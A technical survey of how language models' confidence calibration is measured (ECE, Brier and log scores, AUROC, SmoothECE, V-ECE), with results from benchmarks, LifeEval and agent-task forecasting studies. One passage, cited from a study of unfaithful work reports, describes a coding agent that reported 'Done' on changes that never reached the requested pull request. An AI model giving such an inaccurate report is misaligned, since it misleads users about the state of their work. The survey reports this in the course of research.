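*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues for judging systems by proper scores. It recommends measuring calibration only to decide whether to add a correcting step. This is good advice for a developer who can add that step, but less helpful to someone who reads "100%" on a screen and has to decide whether to check the answer.

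### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The penalty is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.6 at 80% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%.

The example's score is therefore infinite. It would still be infinite if the model had made one false claim of certainty instead of 12, even out of a million such claims. This follows from taking 100% literally, but it makes the score useless for comparing models that round their confidence to whole percentages.

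Researchers can avoid an infinite score by capping confidence just below 100%, but the score then depends on the cap, and the data give no basis for choosing one. The example scores 0.263 with a cap of 99% and 0.371 with a cap of 99.9999%, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

### How bins change the result

Standard software groups answers into bins by confidence, and the choice of bins can change the ECE even in this example, which has only two confidence levels. Ten bins of equal width put 80% and 100% in separate bins and give an ECE of 0.117. With five bins, the result depends on where the software puts answers at exactly 80%. If they go into the top bin, all 1,000 answers share that bin, the two errors partly cancel, and ECE falls to 0.093 and no longer reflects the overconfidence.

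A small change in confidence can have the same effect. In the five-bin version, if the model stated 79.9% instead of 80%, 700 answers would move into another bin and its ECE would rise to 0.118. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines this kind of jump, which also occurs without fixed bins. If every answer in the example had a slightly different confidence, each would form its own group and ECE would be 0.173.

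Wide bins generally understate the error because they average over- and underconfidence together. Small samples tend to overstate it. ECE averages absolute values, so chance deviations can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on answers it gives with 80% confidence, its observed accuracy will miss 80% by about 7 points on average in a bin of 20 answers and by about 0.7 in a bin of 2,000. Dividing the same answers among more bins adds more of this noise because each bin holds fewer answers.

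*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this upward bias by simulating models whose true error was known. The simulations were based on image classifiers, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With under 500 answers, a model's error had to exceed 10 points before it could be reliably told apart from a calibrated model's, and detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000 answers. These figures are only a rough guide to ordinary ECE, because the paper used a version that squares the gaps. Many tests of language models have a few hundred questions, which is too few to establish that one model's ECE of 0.06 is better than another's 0.08.

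### Four remedies

The simplest change is to put an equal number of answers in each bin. Models tend to state high confidence, so equal-width bins leave most answers in the top bin and few in the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had less bias for every binned measure they tried. But stated confidence often takes only a few round values, so equal-count bins can split answers with the same confidence between two bins. With two bins of 500, the example's upper bin would contain all 300 certain answers and 200 of the cautious ones. That bin would look underconfident, and ECE would again be 0.093. Ten bins of 100 would keep the certain and cautious answers in separate bins.

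Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, which also chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher one. If the model's true accuracy rises with its confidence, a fall suggests that the bins have become so small that chance dominates. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used ECE-sweep on 30 open models for this reason. The method is limited for language models because their confidence is sometimes unrelated to accuracy. In the example, accuracy is nearly flat, so chance would probably stop the sweep after a few bins, before it had separated the certain answers from the rest.

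SmoothECE, introduced in *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023), replaces bins with a weighted average in which nearby confidence figures count most, which removes the jumps at bin edges. The width of the averaging matters as much as the width of a bin would, but the method sets it automatically. It searches for the width that equals the resulting error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, so a badly calibrated model gets heavy smoothing. In the example, the width is about 0.09, enough to blur 80% and 100% together, and SmoothECE is about 0.093. Although this method is more refined, it reveals no more of the false certainty than the signed gap does.

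V-ECE, which Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, introduced, also does without bins. It works in these steps:

1. Divide the answers into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, train a program to predict accuracy from confidence.
3. For each answer set aside, ask whether the program's prediction is above or below the model's confidence.
4. If above, record outcome minus confidence. If below, record confidence minus outcome.
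5. Repeat for the other parts and average everything.

If the program gets both directions right in the example, V-ECE is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.117. If it wrongly treats the certain answers as underconfident, their contribution changes sign and the estimate falls to 0.093. The program only needs to get the direction right, and mistakes about direction can only lower the expected estimate. V-ECE is therefore a lower bound on the true error in expectation, whereas ordinary ECE tends to be too high. V-ECE can also separate the two directions, here 0.105 of underconfidence and 0.012 of overconfidence.

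Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-outcome classifiers, using artificial outcomes for which they knew the true error. Most methods that reused the same answers for fitting and scoring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. The default version's median estimate was 84% of the true value. It was not clearly more accurate than equal-count ECE for this type of error, and older methods were better at ranking models by this error. The classifiers worked on tables of data, so it is not yet known how V-ECE performs on the bunched figures that language models state.

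### AUROC, a measure of discrimination

None of these remedies helps with the model that always states its average accuracy. Detecting that problem requires a measure of discrimination, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is chance. Kim and Kang used AUROC to compare prompts.

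The example has 953 × 47 = 44,791 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 10,080 of them and lower confidence in 7,980. The other 26,731 are ties, which count as half a win each:

AUROC = (10,080 + 13,365.5) / 44,791 = 0.523

This agrees with the tiny resolution in the Brier score. The large number of ties is typical of models that use only a few confidence levels. A program that counted ties as losses would give 0.225, which would wrongly suggest that the model's confidence was systematically backwards.

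AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model that inflates all its figures by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. Halving every figure in the example would leave AUROC at 0.523, though the model would state 50% on answers that are right 96% of the time. A constant figure equal to the model's accuracy gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of zero, so reporting both scores exposes it.

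### ConfidenceBench: accuracy and Brier score give different rankings

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a test that uses the Brier score to compare models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts the researchers considered unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

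The last column below, worked out from the accuracy figures, is the Brier score each would have got by always stating its average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
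| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. By Brier score, the difference behind this finding disappears in rounding and is much smaller than the variation between runs. Two other comparisons are better evidence that accuracy does not determine calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 4.6 but had a clearly worse Brier score. The volunteer and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy, but the model's Brier score was twice as high.

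Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the top score, but Gemini's depended more on its higher accuracy. The last column shows that Gemini's confidence figures improved on a constant by 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's SmoothECE was also worse, at 0.115 against 0.059.

The paper reports that five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. This comparison is misleading because guesses among four options are usually wrong, so their uncertainty term is only 0.25 × 0.75. The term is higher for a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five, yet it scored better than it would have by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. Only Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.251 against 0.244, were clearly worse than this constant.

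For the same reason, Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare. The poorly calibrated model in the invented example, with a score of 0.061, would score better than all 15 models and the volunteer only because its tasks are easy.

The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals across the models were on the questions about books, largely over copyright, so some scores partly reflect company policy. On the unknowable questions, stronger models stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, so the questions were probably easier to guess than the researchers intended.

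### What the scores reveal about routine tasks and certainty claims

| Score | Value in the example | Routine tasks | Certainty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | −0.093 | Gives the direction and size of the average error | Can cancel against caution elsewhere |
| ECE | 0.117 | Gives the size of the error but not its direction | Count in proportion to their number, if the bins separate them |
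| Brier score | 0.061 | Mixes calibration with how often the model is right | Barely register when only a few are wrong |
| Logarithmic score | infinite | Gives no information after one false certainty claim | Shows that at least one was wrong, but not how many |
| AUROC | 0.523 | Shows whether confidence helps to find the mistakes | Cannot rank them, since all carry the same figure |

For routine tasks, the signed gap is the most direct measure of underconfidence, and AUROC shows whether the confidence figures would be useful after recalibration. However, the AUROC in the example is based on only 47 mistakes, and a model that is nearly always right needs a large test before its AUROC is reliable.

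When a researcher scores certainty claims separately from other answers, the signed gap, ECE and the Brier score all equal the share of claims that are wrong, because confidence is 1 for every claim. In the example, each score is 12/300, or 0.04.

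## Confidence on easy and hard test questions

Michael and colleagues measured the signed gap for 11 models on the same six sets of questions, which ranged from science quizzes that were easy for nearly every model to logic puzzles that most models got wrong. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they had results. For most questions, each model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was correct.

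Their main finding is overconfidence, with mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. If every question counts equally, their results for each model and question set average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. The gap is 9 points either way, but it combines large overconfidence on some questions with large underconfidence on others, so its size depends on the mix of questions.

### The signed gap on six sets of questions

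BoolQ is a set of true-or-false trivia questions, and SciQ is a multiple-choice science quiz. SAT-EN has reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the US law school entrance exam, such as working out who can give a report on which day under a list of rules. In HaluEval, the model sees a question with a ready-made answer and only rates the chance that the answer is right. LifeEval is a new test in which the model guesses how long a person will live.

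The table gives averages over the 11 models, worked out from the results for each model.

| Question set | Questions used | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
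| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |

On both SciQ and SAT-EN, ten of the 11 models were underconfident, all except Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. OpenAI's o3 was the most underconfident. It got 97.7% of the SAT reading questions right but stated 75.6% confidence on average, a gap of 22 points.

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles than on the SAT questions, although it did much worse on the puzzles. It was overconfident on the puzzles, stating 85.6% confidence and getting 36.0% right, and underconfident on the SAT questions, stating 79.4% confidence and getting 93.1% right.

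BoolQ and HaluEval account for about two-thirds of the questions and almost all of the 9-point average gap, because the errors on the other four sets cancel out almost exactly. If each set counted equally, the average gap would be 7 points. A test with only SciQ and SAT-EN would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Where "easier means underconfident" fails

Ten of the 11 models were overconfident on BoolQ, and only o3 was underconfident, by 3 points. This doesn't fit a simple rule that models are underconfident on easier questions, since eight models scored between 82.9% and 86.1%, which most people would call good. Average stated confidence was above 90% for eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 99.4%, but its accuracy was 84.9%. Its confidence was lower on SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, where its accuracy was much higher.

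Part of the explanation may be that guessing raises scores on true-or-false questions. A model that knew 64% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 82%. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since they would lower every model's score and make justified confidence look excessive. The better models' scores fall in a narrow range, which is weak evidence of such mistakes.

How the researchers asked for confidence may matter too. On the multiple-choice sets, models had to give a probability for every option. A sample reply in the paper gives 95% to mitochondria as the powerhouse of the cell and divides the other 5% among three wrong options. A model that gives each wrong option a little probability will look underconfident on questions it always gets right. On BoolQ, models gave a single figure for their chosen answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because LSAT-AR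 also required a figure for every option and DeepSeek-R1 still averaged 99.7% confidence there.

On LSAT-AR, DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got at least 95% right, while the other seven models got between 29% and 45%. All seven were overconfident, by 26 to 55 points. The puzzles were routine for the four strong models, yet only o3 was underconfident. DeepSeek-R1 was overconfident by 4 points. The two Gemini models were slightly overconfident, but with 86 questions, that could be due to chance.

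Accuracy on HaluEval doesn't measure the models' ability, because the researchers supplied the answers and made half of them false. A model that recognised every true and false answer would have averaged 52% confidence on the questions that remained after cleaning. The average for o3 was close, at 53.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 95.7%, so it must have accepted most of the false answers.

The prompt also told the models that the planted answer was their own and that they must not change it, so the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may explain part of the 17-point gap. However, the HaluEval prompt only said the answer was the model's and did not place it in the assistant's turn.

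### LifeEval, a test with known difficulty

Comparing SAT reading with logic puzzles changes the subject as well as the difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to change only the difficulty. It works in these steps:

1. The researchers give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. For example, an American man has lived to at least 25.
2. The model guesses the age at which he will die.
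3. The model states how likely its guess is to be within a certain number of years of the truth. This radius is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age.

For someone who has reached age a, the probability of dying at a later age i is the chance of surviving every year in between, times the chance of dying at i. If q stands for the chance of dying at a given age, this is

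P(death at i) = (1 − q at a) × (1 − q at a+1) × … × (1 − q at i−1) × (q at i)

The true chance that the guess succeeds is the sum of these probabilities over all ages within the radius. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man who reaches 100 has a 35% chance of dying at that age, a 40% chance at 101 if he gets there, and a 45% chance at 102 if he gets there. A guess of 101 with a radius of one year covers all three ages, so its chance of success is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.45, or about 79%.

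A question's difficulty is one minus the best possible guess's chance of being right. In the example, no guess does better than 101, so the difficulty is 0.21. This measure is calculated mathematically from the question, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is hard. Every guess also has a known chance of being right, so a probability can be judged against that chance rather than against a single right or wrong outcome.

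At the narrowest radius, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of success. At a radius of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence and the true chance was 92.0%. The models went from about 25 points overconfident to 11.5 points underconfident, although the kind of question stayed the same.

### Reasoning models and chat models on LifeEval

Those averages don't show how much the models differ. For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. If a model makes the best possible guesses, a slope of 0 means that, as questions get harder, its confidence falls exactly as fast as its chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't fall at all.

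| Model | Type in the study | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Slope | Figures that are multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 100% |
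| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 48.9% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 29.0% |

The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models, so if difficulty rises by 10 percentage points, overconfidence rises by about 2 points for a reasoning model and 7 for a chat model. All but one of the models guessed almost as well as the life tables allow (an average ceiling of 56.8%), so the models differ mainly in their confidence.

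Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of nearly 1, so its confidence barely changed with the radius. It was close to the hypothetical model that always states 80%. Compared with the average true chances, that model would be overconfident by 70 percentage points at the narrowest radius and underconfident by 12 at the widest.

The division between chat and reasoning models is rough. The study classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but it behaved like a reasoning model here and on LSAT-AR. Both Claude Sonnet models count as reasoning models, though they scored like the chat models on LSAT-AR.

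Chat models gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval replies, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain most of the gaps. But it matters for routine tasks, because a model that is right 97% of the time and uses only multiples of 5% must either understate its reliability at 95% or claim certainty at 100%.

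### What the study left out

Michael and colleagues kept a question only if every model gave a usable answer to it. This made the comparison between models fair but removed 1,216 of the 7,514 questions. The loss was worst on LSAT-AR, where 86 of 230 questions remained. If long puzzles were more likely to produce incomplete replies, the questions that remained were probably easier than the full set.

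They also excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring these. Leaving out expressions of doubt could exaggerate the models' confidence, but the analysis included roughly 69,000 replies, so these 54 can hardly have changed the averages.

Memorisation is a more serious concern. The life tables are public, and Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check all the LifeEval replies for signs that the answering model knew the tables. It found strong evidence in 22.3% of the replies. The share was above 70% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the two best slopes, and zero for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.

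Among replies with no sign of memorisation, the average slopes were almost unchanged, at 0.197 and 0.728. This is good evidence for the chat models, but weak evidence for some of the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had only 35 to 45 such replies each, and o3's slope rose to 0.412. The evidence that reasoning models respond better to difficulty without the tables comes mostly from the two Claude Sonnet models, which had 692 and 483 such replies.

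Even without memorisation, LifeEval involves a different kind of uncertainty from a science quiz. Nobody can know when a 25-year-old will die, so a good confidence figure depends on knowing how widely ages at death vary. On a science quiz, the uncertainty is about whether the model knows the answer. A model could judge one kind of uncertainty well and the other poorly, and Michael and colleagues warn that LifeEval may not generalise.

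Memorisation is also a problem for the other sets. The researchers note that the answers to SciQ are even more likely to have been in the training data. If memorised answers raised accuracy without raising confidence, the models would look more underconfident on a published quiz than on new questions of the same difficulty. Another limitation is that the models date from 2024 and 2025, and several newer generations have since replaced them.

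### Earlier evidence from school and university subjects

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported the hard-easy effect in AI before Michael and colleagues, who describe its discovery as new. Xu, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. They found that the models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, and that the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. The comparison with people is approximate because the human figures came from an older experiment with different questions.

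School level was a poor predictor of how hard the questions were for the models. Claude 3 Sonnet got 48.7% of the high-school physics questions right and 52.0% of the college ones.

The study's evidence for underconfidence is weaker than its summary suggests. When Xu and colleagues asked only for an answer and a confidence figure, all three models scored between 87% and 96% on high-school and college biology, with an expected calibration error of at most 4.2 points. This error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so any average underconfidence was also at most 4.2 points.

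Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), a method proposed by Xu and colleagues, probably made models more underconfident on easy questions. The researcher shows the model ten questions and asks how many it could answer correctly, then asks for the answers in a separate prompt. This cut GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry from 48.5 to 16.1 points, but raised the other two models' error on college biology from under 5 points to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AFCE may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

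Across the nine combinations of subject and level, AFCE reduced GPT-4o's average error by 43%, from 23.2 to 13.2 points. The paper gives a reduction of 58.4% for GPT-4o, but that figure matches its results for Claude 3 Sonnet. The method helps on hard questions but is a doubtful choice for routine ones.

GPT-4o's ordinary confidence was also higher on the harder of two open-ended tests. On 100 questions from NQ-open, a general-knowledge test, its stated confidence was 77.2% and its accuracy was 74%. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a harder factual test, its confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. With AFCE, its confidence was 75% on NQ-open and 25% on SimpleQA, so it could distinguish the two when it didn't have to answer at the same time.

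Xu and colleagues also found that the models became more confident when told to play an expert and less confident when told to play a layman, while their accuracy stayed much the same. Llama and Claude became underconfident when given a persona of any race, gender or age group.

### Overconfidence on both standard and hard tasks

In *Beyond Confidence*, a broader study from May 2026, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues found much less underconfidence. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in coding, mathematics, science, languages and other areas. The "Standard" tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The "Hard" tasks came from newer tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

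Eleven of the 12 models were overconfident on the Standard tasks, and all 12 were on the Hard ones. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was underconfident by 2.5 points on the Standard tasks and overconfident by 19.6 on the Hard ones. Difficulty clearly increased overconfidence, from an average of about 20 points on the Standard tasks to 42 on the Hard ones.

However, Standard tasks could still be hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list the average accuracy for some of them, and it was above 90% on only three, with a high of 94%. Models found the right checkmate in 24% of chess positions and the right pronunciation of Japanese characters 4% of the time. So these results don't contradict the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN, where most models were right at least 94% of the time.

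The ratings are also not probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0% and its highest 100%. If a model's ratings ranged from 7 to 10, an 8 would become 33% and a 10 would count as certainty, even if a 10 meant only "very confident". The direction of the average gap is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

The researchers also asked models to rate their effort, and treated low effort as a prediction of success. On the Standard tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence ratings implied that it was overconfident by 25 points, while its effort ratings for the same answers implied that it was underconfident by 12. How cautious a model appears therefore depends partly on which self-assessment researchers ask for. In most cases, the effort ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence ratings did.

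### When confidence does not follow difficulty

A small test shows how a model can miss differences in difficulty altogether. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked eight models 12 factual questions, such as who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100% confidence on 11 of them and 95% on the twelfth. The scoring program marked eight of its 12 answers right.

At least one of the four answers marked wrong was correct. The model named the right physicists but included a middle initial that the answer key lacked. Twelve questions are also far too few to estimate accuracy, since eight right answers out of 12 are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 90%. The uniform confidence is a more reliable finding than the size of the gap.

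The same model did vary its confidence on another of Oliveira's tests, which had 24 questions and a 1-to-10 scale, and its confidence was moderately related to whether it was right. It was also nearly certain on BoolQ, at 99.3%, but less certain on SciQ and SAT-EN. One possible explanation is that the model tends to state the maximum when asked for a single 0-to-100% figure for a short factual answer, but considers the alternatives when asked for a figure for each option.

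Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked models to rate the difficulty of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Some versions included an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Across 38 models, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the problems that contained it as easier. Accuracy fell most on problems they rated as easy. The models rated difficulty, not their own confidence, but the results suggest that a researcher can deliberately make a model misjudge how easy a problem is.

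### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models are more accurate, so more questions should be routine for them, but the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still come from questions it often got wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering by AI agents, with "clean" and "buried" versions of the questions. In the clean version, the model gave 123 answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Their mean confidence was 98.5%, which implies about two mistakes, but 21 were wrong. In the buried version, the accuracy of such answers was slightly lower, at 81.4%, and their mean confidence was almost unchanged.

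Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels in the same test. Across models from six companies, 72% of the 167 wrong answers came with confidence above 80%.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, then asked it to settle the 87 that remained after an audit. The model was more confident in a problem it settled than in one it didn't 71% of the time, well above chance, so it still had some sense of difficulty even on research problems.

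The earlier *ConfidenceBench* results show that a newer version isn't always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 14.1 points, higher than both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6. The benchmark's questions were too hard to show how well calibrated the models are on routine ones.

### How general underconfidence on easy questions is

The table of Michael and colleagues' results covers the four question sets that had an answer key, which gives 44 combinations of model and question set.

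| Accuracy of the model on the set | Combinations | Underconfident | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 90% to 95% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Below 90% | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Models were therefore usually underconfident where they were right at least 90% of the time. All three exceptions in the top row were on LSAT-AR. Underconfidence was more common partly because a model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2 points but underconfident by far more.

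Of the 20 underconfident cases in the first two rows, 19 come from a single study, so the cases are not fully independent. That study used two published multiple-choice tests, SciQ and SAT-EN, and asked for a probability for every option. Underconfidence across the 20 cases ranged from under 1 point for Llama 3.1 70B on SciQ to 22 for o3 on SAT-EN. GPT-4o was right more than 90% of the time on each of three sets of questions, but it was underconfident by 14 points on SAT-EN, 5 on SciQ, and at most about 4 on the biology questions that Xu and colleagues used.

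The pattern may also be weaker in models that state near-certainty on almost everything. If GPT-5.6 Sol kept its average stated confidence of 98.5% on questions it always got right, it would be underconfident by only 1.5 points. That small gap would come from the same near-certainty that made it overconfident by 16 points on harder questions.

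## Confidence about completing practical tasks

People now often ask language models to complete tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, rather than answer questions. An agent is a model that uses tools to do such work. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps.

Researchers ask agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. An estimate beforehand helps a user decide whether to give the agent the task. A low estimate partway through could justify stopping, and the user can use a final estimate to decide how carefully to check the result.

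### Why a task is harder to judge than an answer

Small errors in an agent's confidence about each step add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the agent believes it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will expect to succeed about 82% of the time, so overestimating each step by one percentage point makes it overestimate the whole task by 15. This calculation is simplified, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes. But *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that early misjudgments can also make later errors worse, and that tools add randomness.

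The agent also has to predict how someone will judge its work. Software benchmarks usually run tests that the agent never sees, and users care about things that no test covers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update a particular pull request (a proposed change awaiting review), but that pull request was linked to a different copy of the code and never received the changes.

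If an agent has misread the request, its own checks may not catch the mistake, because it will probably check its work against the same misreading.

### Forecasts before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) started with short tasks, a set of 1,140 Python problems. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each problem in one attempt. They told the models not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences. They also turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't work out the solution before forecasting.

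Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most could still predict better than chance which problems they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) did something similar with longer tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer's terminal to configure software, process data or repair code. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model with 744 billion parameters, with two small models with 9 billion each. Each model saw only the task description and gave five forecasts, which the researchers averaged. They measured its success rate on each task over up to 32 attempts, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

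The mean forecasts below are worked out from the reported success rates and gaps. TBLite has 100 tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Mean forecast | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | +13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | +22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | +38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | +15 points |
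| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | +41 points |

On the harder benchmark, all three models' forecasts fell by nearly as much as their success rates, so overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. The hard-easy effect was therefore much weaker here than on exam questions. The differences between models were larger. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Its success rate on TBLite was 13 points higher than Qwen's, but its average forecast was slightly lower.

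### Whether failure makes a model more careful

Barkan and colleagues also gave models a chance to learn from their mistakes by offering each one a series of nine coding contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so a contract was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. The model estimated that chance before each decision and received the result of every contract it accepted. The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

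Half the contracts came from 271 problems that every model had solved in testing, and half from 193 that every model had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore break even on average, while a perfect judge would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Its profit rose because it turned down more of the contracts it rated as risky, although it had become no better at ranking contracts by its chance of success.

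Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its forecast was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. This is some evidence that the models' stated confidence was meaningful, because a model that produced the figures only to satisfy the prompt would probably not have acted on them so regularly.

### Forecasts during and after the work

To study longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each make up to 70 tool calls per task. The models estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after submitting a solution.

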